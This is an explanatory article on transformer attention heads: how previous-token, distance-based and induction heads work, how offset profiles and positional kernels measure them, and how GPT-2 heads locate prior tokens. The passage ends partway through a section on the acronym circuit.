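# Positional and distance-based attention heads, and how reversing token order tells them from previous-token heads

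## Attention, token position and the previous-token head

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that carry information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for translation, and most language models now use it. Some heads attend to tokens based on content, such as an earlier mention of the same name. Others attend based on position, such as to the token one back, the token three back, or the last several tokens, whatever those tokens are. The best-known positional head is the previous-token head, which puts most of its attention on the token immediately before the current one. One way to find heads that depend on position is to reverse or shuffle the tokens and record what changes. Interpreting the result takes some care because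 of how attention works.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this as P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) ∏ P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ). Suppose each of the seven words in "Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage and Ada" is one token. After the second "Ada", a good model should give "Lovelace" a high probability.

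The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward network. Both add their output to a running sum at each position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into probabilities for the next token. Because the feed-forward network processes each position separately, information about "Lovelace" can reach the second "Ada" only through an attention head.

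### One attention head

Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. It then computes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad h_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The attention score sᵢⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, and d is the number of dimensions in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes the model's parameters. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix W_O and adds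 it to the residual stream at position i.

The sums stop at i because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The mask also makes training efficient. The model can compute its predictions for all positions of a text at once, and each prediction still draws only on tokens to its left (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021, *Train Short, Test Long*).

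Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, while W_V and W_O determine what it moves from there. Whether a head is positional depends only on its queries and keys. Two heads may both attend to the previous token but copy different information from it.

### Why position has to be added

The attention score between positions i and j depends only on the vectors at those positions. If those vectors encode only the tokens' content, the score cannot depend on how far apart the tokens are.

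Without the mask, reordering the input tokens reorders the attention layer's outputs in exactly the same way. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), where X is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors and P is a matrix that reorders those rows. The equation holds because reordering the rows reorders the queries, keys and values in the same way, so every pair of tokens keeps its score. Each softmax then runs over the same set of numbers, and a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of reversal, where running the layer on a text backwards produces the original outputs in reverse order.

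The mask breaks this symmetry only partly within a single layer. The example reads "Ada and Babbage Charles met Lovelace Ada" when reversed. The last token is still "Ada", and the same six tokens come before it. A first-layer head without position information therefore computes the same query, the same collection of keys and the same output at the final position in both orders. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, gives the example of (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), for which one causal layer produces the same output at c.

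A second layer can distinguish (a, b, c) from (b, a, c). After one layer, the vector for a in (a, b, c) depends only on a, while the vector for b depends on both a and b. In (b, a, c), the vector for b depends only on b, and the vector for a depends on both. The second layer therefore receives different vectors in the two cases, and its output at c can differ. Irie traces the observation to work from 2019 that trained language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without position encoding and found that they performed well.

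Most designers nevertheless supply position explicitly. Four arrangements matter for what follows.

Learned absolute embeddings are the simplest way to encode position. The model has a table with one trainable vector per position and adds the vector for position i to the embedding of the token at that position. GPT-3 works this way. The table has a fixed length, so positions beyond it have no vector.

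*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which leaves the embeddings unchanged and rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. In the dot product of a query at position i and a key at position j, the two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the score only through the offset i − j, the number of tokens back from the current one.

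ALiBi, by Press and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the offset, so sᵢⱼ becomes sᵢⱼ − m(i − j). Each head has its own constant slope m. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, so some heads penalize distance steeply and others hardly at all.

The last option is no explicit encoding, often called NoPE, where order enters only through the causal mask and the stacking of layers.

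RoPE is now the default, according to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), though recent models increasingly mix schemes. *ConvPE* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 has no position encoding in its global-attention layers, and *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) lists Command R7B and SmolLM3 among models that combine RoPE layers with layers that have no position encoding (NoPE). Enouen and Galhotra compared how 22 open models retrieve an item from a list in the prompt. The 13 models with uniform RoPE relied more on the item's place in the list than on either of two content-based mechanisms, while the nine that varied the encoding across layers relied most on a content-based mechanism. A controlled comparison of small trained models suggests that the encoding causes this difference. Restricting half the layers to a short window of recent tokens did not produce the shift toward content-based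 retrieval, but when RoPE was also removed from the remaining layers, the ratio of positional to content-based retrieval roughly halved. "Positional" here refers to an item's place in the list, such as third or fourth, rather than a fixed number of tokens back, so the finding bears only indirectly on previous-token heads.

Even under pure RoPE, attention weights don't depend purely on offset. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) explain why in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* Even if every score depends on offset alone, the softmax denominator sums over all the tokens in view, and there are more of these at position 200 than at position 3. The same offset therefore gets a different weight early in a text than late in it. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they examined, traces of absolute position were concentrated in the first five positions and small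 after the first 25, so tests on very short sequences may be unreliable.

### The previous-token head and the induction circuit

A positional head's attention depends on the positions of tokens, not on what the tokens are. A previous-token head is a positional head that puts most of its attention weight on the token immediately before the current one (offset 1).

Putting most of the weight on one token takes a large difference in scores, because the softmax divides a fixed total among all the tokens in view. If the other tokens all have equal scores, the previous token's score must be about 6.8 higher to hold 90% of the weight among 100 tokens, and about 9.1 higher among 1,000. Heads in trained models often attend to other tokens as well. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues found in the first layer of a two-layer model attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat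 to the current token and the token two back. They also show a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current or the previous token. How much weight a head must put on offset 1 to count as a previous-token head is partly a matter of convention.

Ferrando and colleagues cite previous-token heads in BERT (a model that reads in both directions), in the encoders of translation systems and in GPT-2 Small, where some known circuits depend on them. Researchers have suggested that one function of these heads is to join the two tokens of a name.

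The best-understood role of previous-token heads is in the induction circuit, a pair of heads in different layers that continues a repeated pattern. Given a sequence A B … A, the circuit raises the probability of B. In the example, A is "Ada" and B is "Lovelace".

The previous-token head acts first, in the earlier layer. At "Lovelace" it attends one token back, to "Ada", and adds a copy of information about "Ada" to the residual stream at "Lovelace". The stream at that position now records that "Ada" came just before. This information occupies its own dimensions, so it need not disturb what the stream already holds about "Lovelace".

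The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "Ada", it forms a query from the current token, while its keys come from the dimensions where the previous-token head stored each preceding token. The key at "Lovelace" encodes "Ada", so it matches the query and gets a high score, and the head attends to "Lovelace". The head's value and output matrices copy "Lovelace" forward and raise its probability as the next token. Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as shifting the keys by one token, so that a query for A leads the head to attend to the token after A. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start of the text and does little.

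*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence, so a head that still finds the right token must be using the repetition. The paper also reports that induction heads form during a short phase early in training, when the model gains most of its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The evidence connecting the two is causal for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large models.

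A model can have an induction head without a previous-token head. The Transformer Circuits Thread exercises, published alongside the work of Elhage and colleagues, describe a second way to build an induction head in models that keep position embeddings in the residual stream. One head finds the earlier "Ada" by its content and copies its position embedding. A later head rotates that embedding forward by one place and attends there. Neither head attends to offset 1. This construction fails with RoPE because RoPE does not put position into the values that heads copy.

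### What a change of order can mean

If reordering the seven words changes the model's prediction after the final "Ada", the prediction depends on word order, but at least four kinds of dependence would produce that change.

It may depend on the previous token. In the original order that is "and"; in the reversed order it is "Lovelace".

It may depend on a token at some other fixed offset, through what can be called a distance-based head. After the token order is reversed, a head fixed on offset 2 would attend to "met" instead of "Babbage". A head fixed on offset 3 would attend to "Charles" both times, because "Charles" is in the middle, so a head that ignores content can still keep the same target after a reversal.

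A head may also spread its attention over the last several tokens, with less weight on those farther back. No single offset then matters much, but reversing the token order still replaces most of the nearby tokens with ones that were far away.

Finally, the prediction may depend on content matched across positions. A symbolic head follows particular content wherever it moves. One that attends from "Ada" to an earlier "Ada" would find it at the start of the text in both orders. An induction head also matches content, but it attends to the token after the match. That token is "Lovelace" in the original text and "and" in the reversed text, so the head's attention changes with the order even though it has no preferred distance from the current token.

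These shifts are derived from the definitions, not measured. They show why a changed prediction is weak evidence for a previous-token head. Attention offsets are not conclusive either, because heads can combine. According to the same exercises, small transformers often have several heads that attend one token back and none that attend two back. Two previous-token heads in successive layers can together carry information forward two positions, with each head moving it one position. A prediction can therefore depend on the token two back even if no head attends to that token.

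## Kinds of distance-based head and how they are measured

A head's offset profile is its average attention weight at each offset, measured over many texts. It shows which distances the head attends to most. A previous-token head has a tall peak at offset 1, while other distance-based heads peak at other offsets or have no clear peak.

### The offset profile

In a text of n tokens, a head's average attention weight at offset r is

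$$A(r)=\frac{1}{n-r}\sum_{i=r+1}^{n}a_{i,\,i-r},$$

where the sum covers every token that has another token r places before it. Averaging A(r) over many texts gives the profile, and its value at offset 1 is the previous-token score. Researchers use either ordinary text or random tokens. Random tokens have no grammar or familiar phrases, so a peak that appears on them probably reflects position.

The table gives invented attention profiles for four heads at a token that can attend to 100 tokens, including itself. The slowly decaying head gives each token 5% less weight than the token after it. The last column is the average offset, weighted by attention.

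| Head | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 4 | Offsets 5–99 in total | Mean offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Two-back | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Slowly decaying | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 18.4 |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 49.5 |

The previous-token score identifies the first head but gives little information about the other three. Classifying heads by this score also requires a cutoff. The two-back head scores 0.20, 20 times the uniform head's score, so it would count as a previous-token head if the cutoff were too low.

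Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, computed A(r) for three models with RoPE: Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They call it the average slash score, because attention to a fixed offset forms a diagonal line in a plot of the weights. Using 500 texts cut to 6,000 tokens, they found heads with a score of at least 0.1 at offsets below 5 in all three models. A uniform head would score only about 0.0014 at offset 1 in texts of that length, but a head can reach 0.1 with 90% of its attention at other offsets.

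They then repeated the measurement on sequences of 6,000 random tokens. Most of the heads kept at least half of their original score, and scores were generally similar or higher, so these short-range preferences evidently do not depend on meaningful text.

Some heads in the Llama and Qwen models also had peaks at offsets above 500, such as 804, 937 and 1,934 in Qwen. These peaks are weak, with scores around 0.001, compared with about 0.0004 for uniform attention at offset 937. A cutoff of 0.001 would also flag offsets below 10 in almost every head, because the words that matter in ordinary text tend to be close by. Cheng and colleagues therefore searched for distant peaks only between offsets 500 and 5,000.

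In GPT-2 Small, previous-token scores on random tokens fall off gradually from head to head, with no natural cutoff. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) therefore extends the label to heads among the ten highest scorers. It also describes an "identity head", which attends to the current token, so its attention peaks at offset 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, even the strongest previous-token head put only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Many other heads also put a substantial share there.

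A head could average 60% by putting 60% of its weight on the previous token every time, or by putting all of its weight there 60% of the time. *WavePrune* (2026) requires more consistency, with nearly all tokens putting nearly all their attention on the same offset. If "nearly all" means 90% in both places, a qualifying head must average at least 81%, so the head in the four-layer model would not qualify.

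Other measures discard most of the profile. *BOSCH* (2026) ranks heads from local to global by their total attention within a window of recent tokens. This ranking is useful for deciding which heads could work with a short window, but the previous-token and two-back heads in the table would both get a perfect score with a window of four tokens.

### The 90% rule and mean distance

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) gave an influential early definition. It called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. The paper studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French, focusing on the encoder, which reads the English sentence. The heads that met the definition attended to the previous token (position −1) or the next token (+1). Unlike a GPT-style model, an encoder can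 have next-token heads because it has no causal mask.

The rule depends only on where the largest weight falls. The slowly decaying head in the table would pass, because its largest weight is always on the current token, even though that token gets only 5% of its attention. This was not a problem for the heads that Voita and colleagues found, because each head's largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

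To find out which heads mattered, they attached a gate to each head's output and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. They kept the decoder, which writes the translation, fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations, by only 0.15. On a dataset of film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

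Heads with a recognizable function tended to be pruned last. These included positional heads, heads that followed grammatical relations, and one that attended to rare words. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had every type. With further pruning, some positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations, so a head's role can change when others are removed. The experiment is good evidence that attention to neighboring tokens helped these translation models, but it does not isolate the contribution of previous-token heads.

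Grammar and position are easy to confuse because grammatically related words are often adjacent. On one dataset, always choosing the most common relative position found a noun's adjective 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the best head. Voita and colleagues therefore called a head syntactic only if it beat this kind of baseline by at least 10%.

The same confusion arises in GPT-2 Small. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) analyzed the model's attention on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero), a previous-token head, put 42% of its attention on grammatically related words, the most of any head. That matches how often adjacent words in these sentences were grammatically related.

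Vig and Belinkov showed that head 4.11 was positional using a measure they call attention variability. For each pair of positions, it compares the attention weight in each sentence with the average weight across sentences. A purely positional head has the same weights in every sentence, so its variability is zero. Head 4.11 scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of any head. Low variability does not show which positions a head attends to, since a head that attends equally to all positions would also score zero. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, though the positional patterns appeared consistent beyond that.

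They also measured how far back each head looks on average:

$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}} .$$

Mean distance was greatest in the deepest layers, but it also varied widely among heads in the same layer. It omits much of the information in a head's profile. A head that splits its attention equally between offsets 0 and 2 has a mean distance of 1, the same as a perfect previous-token head, but gives no attention to the previous token. A small amount of distant attention can also dominate the mean. A head with 98% of its weight on offset 1 and 2% on offset 99 has a mean distance of about 3, which is greater than that of the two-back head in the table.

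A large mean distance can come from a head that averages over a long stretch of text or from one that attends to a specific distant word. Measuring spread as well helps somewhat to tell them apart. Vig and Belinkov used entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. Head 5.1 had the greatest mean distance of any head, at 14.2 tokens, but one of the lowest entropies. It attended to particular words in repeated phrases, which could be far apart.

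Researchers still use mean distance for broad comparisons. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens over several steps. Removing the quarter of heads with the greatest mean distance lowered accuracy more than removing the quarter with the smallest, especially when the relevant evidence was far from the mask. These models read in both directions, but mean distance ignores direction, so it cannot distinguish a previous-token head from a next-token head.

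### Positional kernels

An offset profile combines the effects of position and content. In some models it is possible to separate them. Suppose the key at position j is the sum of a position part pⱼ and a content part cⱼ. The attention score is then also a sum, and the exponential in the softmax turns it into a product:

$$e^{s_{ij}}=e^{q_i\cdot p_j/\sqrt d}\;e^{q_i\cdot c_j/\sqrt d}=P_{ij}\,C_{ij}.$$

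Normalizing the position factor by itself gives the positional kernel K, and the attention weights follow from the kernel and the content factor:

$$K_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}}{\sum_{m\le i}P_{im}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{K_{ij}\,C_{ij}}{\sum_{m\le i}K_{im}\,C_{im}} .$$

Normalization removes an ambiguity, because moving a constant from the content part of every score to the position part multiplies all the P values by the same factor, which cancels out in K. In the first layer, the kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same.

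For example, suppose a head has three tokens in view and its kernel is 0.1 at offset 0, 0.8 at offset 1 and 0.1 at offset 2. If the content factors are equal, these are also its attention weights. If the token two back has a content factor eight times larger than the others, the weights become 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The kernel is still largest at offset 1, but the head now attends equally to the tokens one and two back. A head is therefore positional only if its content factors vary little compared with its position factors.

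GPT-2 Small's kernels fall into three broad types: sharp local kernels that cover about the last five tokens, kernels that decay slowly over about 50 tokens, and nearly uniform kernels. All three appear among the 12 heads of the first layer.

| Kernel | First-layer heads in GPT-2 Small | What the heads attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp and local | 3, 4, 7 | The last few tokens, which helps join word pieces and recognize common phrases |
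| Slowly decaying | 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | A broad average of recent tokens |
| Slowly decaying | 1 | Nearby copies of the current token |
| Nearly uniform | 5 | Copies of the current token at any distance |
| Nearly uniform | 11 | Unclear |

A kernel does not fully describe a head. Heads 1 and 5 attend to copies of the current token, so where they attend depends largely on content, and their kernels only determine how much they favor nearby copies. The six heads that average recent tokens also respond to content to varying degrees. Head 6 gives more weight to keywords, head 8 gives more to common words such as "the", and head 10 gives extra weight to copies of the current token.

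Together, these six heads produce roughly a weighted count of the last 50 or so tokens, with little information about their exact order. Later parts of the model can use this to recognize the topic or language of a passage. In the first layer, for example, some neurons respond to British spellings, and others to words about cooking or religion.

The effective token count measures how widely a kernel spreads its weight. It is 1/ΣK², where the sum is over the positions in view. A kernel that spreads its weight equally over m tokens has a count of m. If the four profiles in the first table were kernels, their counts would be about 1.4, 2.4, 39 and 100. The count does not depend on where the weight falls, so a head that always attended only to the token 900 positions back would have a count of 1, the same as a perfect previous-token head.

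By this measure, sharp local kernels are especially common in the third and fourth layers of GPT-2 Small, while the second layer has more slowly decaying and uniform ones. Head 5.1 has the greatest mean distance, but its kernel is nearly uniform. It is an induction head, and it often attends to distant tokens because the matching words are there, not because of their distance.

Separating keys into position and content relies on several assumptions, the first of which is that each key is the sum of a position part and a content part. GPT-2 adds learned position embeddings to token embeddings, but it then normalizes the sum, which rescales both parts by an amount that depends on the token. In the first layer this scale varies only modestly, so the separation is a good approximation.

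Isolating the position part is less reliable in later layers, because the residual stream there can hold position information that depends on the text, such as which sentence a token is in. Averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts can still give an estimate, provided the average content is the same at every position. That condition fails at the start of a text, because many heads attend to the first token when no other token matches their query strongly, so the estimate should leave out the first few positions.

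The kernel also depends on the query, but in GPT-2 Small different query tokens produce similar kernels, so it is reasonable to treat a head's kernel as a fixed property.

Other position encodings need different treatment. ALiBi's distance penalty is already a separate position term. By itself, it gives a kernel that shrinks by a factor of e⁻ᵐ with each token back, where m is the head's slope. The kernel halves about every 1.4 tokens at a slope of 1/2 and about every 177 tokens at a slope of 1/256. In both cases the kernel is largest at offset 0, so the penalty alone cannot create a previous-token head. With RoPE, position and content do not separate into two terms, but a kernel is still a useful approximation for a head if the kernel changes little from one key to another.

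### A head that looks two tokens back

Some heads look two tokens back. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines one in the first layer of a two-layer attention-only model. The same layer also contains a previous-token head, so the two are easy to compare.

The analysis ran the model on random tokens with only the position embeddings, with only the token embeddings, and with both. With position embeddings alone, the previous-token head put essentially all its attention on offset 1. The look-back-two head was less precise, putting about 0.59 of its attention on offset 2, 0.28 on offset 1 and 0.10 on offset 3.

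Adding the token embeddings blurred both patterns. The previous-token head split most of its attention between the previous token and the start-of-text token, with about 0.07 each on the current token and the token two back. The look-back-two head computed something like a weighted average of the last five tokens, with the most weight still on the token two back.

The look-back-two head lies between a head with a fixed offset and one that averages recent tokens. Testing only whether its attention peaks at offset 2 would not show how much it uses the neighboring tokens, and a test for local attention would not reveal the peak.

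### What averages can miss

Attention to the first token can distort every measure described so far. In GPT-2 Small, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and more than 97% in some heads. They treated this as a default for when a head finds nothing relevant, and excluded it. In an offset profile, attention to the first token spreads out instead of forming a peak, because each later token is at a different offset from the first. This lowers the values elsewhere in the profile. For example, a head that gives 55% of its attention to the first token and 40% to the previous one has a previous-token score of 0.40, but excluding the first token and rescaling the remaining weights raises the score to 0.89.

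The first number measures how much of the head's output comes from the previous token, and the second measures how the head distributes the rest of its attention. Cheng and colleagues excluded attention involving the first four positions for similar reasons.

The first position can also be an exception to a head's usual behavior. In the two-layer model, position embeddings alone did not make the previous-token head attend from the second token to the first. The induction circuit also failed when the repeated pair first appeared at the start of the sequence. After seeing A B and then A again, the model normally gave B a probability of 0.055, but this fell to 0.0000072 when the first A was in the first position. This is probably because the model always saw a special start token there during training. An average over all positions would barely show the failure.

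A head may also act positionally on only some text. The strongest previous-token head that Bushnaq and colleagues found also attends to boundary tokens, such as punctuation, line breaks and some common words like "the" and "and". They split the model's query and key matrices into simpler components. One query component is active on nearly every token. It produces attention to recent tokens when paired with one key component, and attention to boundary tokens when paired with another. The second key component matters on only about 16% of tokens, so an average over all tokens largely hides it.

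Random tokens can also hide a head that attends one token back only inside names, because they rarely trigger it and its previous-token score will be low. On ordinary text, a head that follows meaning will often attend to nearby tokens, so it can appear to be distance-based. Comparing the two kinds of input helps, as does measuring how much a head's attention varies across texts.

Even an exact offset profile may not show what a head is doing. Suppose a head always attends to the most recent punctuation mark, in texts where each token has a 5% chance of being one. The mark is at offset 0 with probability 0.05, at offset 1 with probability 0.05 × 0.95, and so on. The head's average profile is almost identical to that of the slowly decaying head in the first table, which attends by distance rather than content. A head that counts characters can also have a blurred profile, because the same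 number of characters may span two tokens in one place and five in another.

The two heads look alike on average but differ on individual texts, where the punctuation head attends to a single token each time and the decaying head spreads its attention over dozens. Permuting the tokens also distinguishes them, because the punctuation head's attention moves with the punctuation while the decaying head's attention stays at the same positions.

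## How a head finds a given distance

An attention head uses its queries and keys to find the token at a given distance. In GPT-2, the queries and keys get positional information from the position embeddings and the causal mask, and in most newer models they get it from the rotations of RoPE. Researchers have worked out most of the details by studying previous-token heads, and not all of these details apply to other distances.

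### Matching position vectors

With learned absolute embeddings, a head can find a fixed offset by matching position vectors. Suppose the vectors lie on a circle, with position i at angle ωi, so that pᵢ = (cos ωi, sin ωi). Let the query be the vector itself, and let the key matrix turn the vector forward by r positions. Then

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\cos\big(\omega(i-j-r)\big),$$

which is largest when i − j = r. One pair of matrices works at every position, because turning a vector by a fixed angle is a linear operation. Setting r to 1 gives a previous-token head, and setting it to 3 gives a head that looks three tokens back.

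Liu, in *Sparse attention 4*, trained a very small model to do something similar. The model has one attention layer and two-dimensional embeddings, and it must read four tokens and output the third, the one before the last. It fails without position embeddings. When they are included, training moves the third position's vector to one side along the direction s = (1, 1) and the other three vectors to the opposite side. The combined query-key matrix gives sᵀW_QW_Kᵀs = −1.1, so positions get high attention scores for those on the opposite side and low scores for those on their own. The last token therefore attends to the third.

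Liu notes that the same analysis applies to a token at any other distance. However, this model predicts only from the last position, so it needs to learn only one fixed position, whereas a previous-token head in a language model has to find a different position for each token.

GPT-2 Small has 1,024 learned position vectors, which form a helix along their three main directions, so the model could use something like the circular construction. But this construction is imprecise. If one turn of the circle took 100 positions, the scores at offsets r and r + 1 would differ by only 0.2% of the maximum, and a little noise from the tokens' content could make the head attend to the wrong position.

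GPT-2's strongest previous-token heads do not depend on exact position vectors. Averaging the position embeddings in groups of ten gives ten neighboring tokens the same vector, so a head that matched those vectors could not tell those tokens apart. Yet the attention patterns of heads 4.11, 2.2 and 3.3 barely change. On a prompt that calls for repeating an earlier word, the model still gives the right word a probability above 99%. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100. Evidently the embeddings supply a rough position and the exact order comes from somewhere else.

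### Order from the causal mask

The other source is the causal mask. If a first-layer head attends equally to every token the mask allows, each token gets a weight of 1/i at position i, so the first token's share falls from 1/2 at position 2 to 1/3 at position 3. Whatever the head copies from the first token weakens in the same proportion, and a head in a later layer can read the position from the strength of the copied signal. This is precise only near the start of the sequence, because the share changes by just 0.000025 between positions 200 and 201.

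Preventing every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts head 4.11's attention pattern, even with the position embeddings intact. This shows that 4.11 relies on information that earlier heads write. That information may not be a count of tokens, because the intervention also stops earlier previous-token heads from copying content.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, give broader evidence that the mask can provide positional information. They studied language models with no position encoding, using probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal vectors. The probes could recover absolute position throughout the network. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each one.

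Some positional information is present without training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) fed random vectors into a transformer with random, frozen weights and found that probes could recover position, more accurately in deeper networks. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the information to similarity between nearby embeddings. Uniform attention would produce such similarity, because neighboring tokens average almost the same earlier tokens, while distant tokens have fewer in common.

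The mask doesn't fully substitute for position encoding, though. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on data with a positional bias toward either the beginning or the end of the sequence. Models with sinusoidal encoding or RoPE learned both biases, while models with only the mask learned just the bias toward the beginning. A previous-token head has to favor the latest tokens, so the mask probably complements GPT-2's position embeddings instead of replacing them.

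A single head also cannot find the previous token from the mask alone. *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves this using a start token followed by the same token twice. Without position information, the two copies have identical keys, so they get identical scores and each receives less than half of the attention. The proof covers a head working in isolation, as in the first layer, but heads in later layers can use information from earlier layers.

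### A slope with the current token removed

The mask can help in a simpler way when a head's scores rise steadily toward later tokens. Because the mask hides future tokens, the most recent ones get the most attention.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found such a slope in the first layer of GPT-2 using only the model's weights. In that layer, each key has a token part and a position part, and each query has the same two parts plus a constant bias, so their product has six terms. Four terms pair the query's token or position with the key's token or position. The other two come from the bias and depend only on the key's token or position.

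The last of these, the bias paired with the key's position, rises almost steadily through the text. This has the same effect as ALiBi, because for a token at position i, ALiBi's penalty −m(i − j) equals mj minus a constant, which doesn't affect the softmax. The term that pairs two positions is wavy, but it also favors nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two and applied the softmax, the waves almost disappeared and attention fell mainly on recent tokens.

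For head 7 of that layer, the result closely matched the attention weights measured on web text at position 500. It did not match for head 1, because the term that compares token content dominates there. That term ranges from about −50 to 100, while the term for paired positions ranges from −40 to 0, and the head mostly attends to the current token. Head 7 is not purely positional either, since its content term favors tokens that often form a pair with the current one, such as "sap" before "iens" in "sapiens".

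A slope by itself gives a broad kernel with its maximum at offset 0. To get a previous-token head, the model has to remove the current token, and heads 2.2 and 3.3 do this by giving a low score to any token whose content matches the current one. The previous token is then the latest one left. If scores rise by m per token and the current token gets no attention, the share of offset 1 in a long text is

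$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+e^{-2m}+\cdots}=1-e^{-m}.$$

Heads 2.2 and 3.3 give the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. According to this formula, that requires a slope of about 1.1 per token, and giving the previous token 99% of the attention would require a slope of about 4.6.

The slope in these heads also comes from a helix, but not the one in the original embeddings. Running the model on one token repeated 1,024 times, then subtracting the average vector, isolates the position information in the residual stream at each layer. By layer 2 the helix has changed, though it lies in nearly the same directions as before. Head 2.2's queries point along this helix toward later positions rather than at one particular position. Averaging the original embeddings does little harm because the first layers rebuild a usable helix, but averaging the updated vectors just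 before layer 2 badly damages the head.

These heads exclude the current token based on its content, so they have trouble when the same token occurs twice in a row. The previous token then matches the current one, and its score drops too. A single head fails in the same case in the proof by Barbero and colleagues.

ALiBi models could use the same method, since they already have the slope. The steepest slope in an eight-head model is 1/2, which would give offset 1 only 39% of the attention, so a strong previous-token head would also have to rely on its queries and keys.

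### Head 4.11 and the acronym circuit

Head 4.11 attends to the previous token much more cleanly than 2.2 or 3.3. The scores of those earlier heads dip at the current token, whereas 4.11 has a distinct peak at offset 1, even before the mask and softmax. Averaging the position vectors just before layer 4 hardly affects it.

Head 4.11 is best understood as combining the results of at least six rougher heads: 1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7. Each copies some information from the previous token to the current one. A query made from that information would match the key of the token it came from, and several noisy copies together could give a sharper match than any one alone. The exact signal that 4.11 reads is less certain than its dependence on earlier heads.

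The induction circuit in turn uses head 4.11's output. In one test, GPT-2 predicted "turtle" as the next word with 99% probability because "turtle" had followed "ninja" earlier in the prompt. Redirecting 4.11's attention so that "pirate" received the information about "ninja", and doubling the head's output, raised the probability of "pirate" to 65% and cut that of "turtle" to 26%. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output changed little, probably because other previous-token heads still supplied the correct information.

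The head also belongs to a circuit that completes acronyms. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, tested GPT-2 Small on 800 invented names such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", each followed by an opening bracket. The model should then write the acronym, here WVZ. Each word consisted of two tokens, its capital letter and the rest. They found that eight of the model's 144 heads are enough, because when they replaced the output of each of the other 136 with its average, the model performed as well as before or slightly better.

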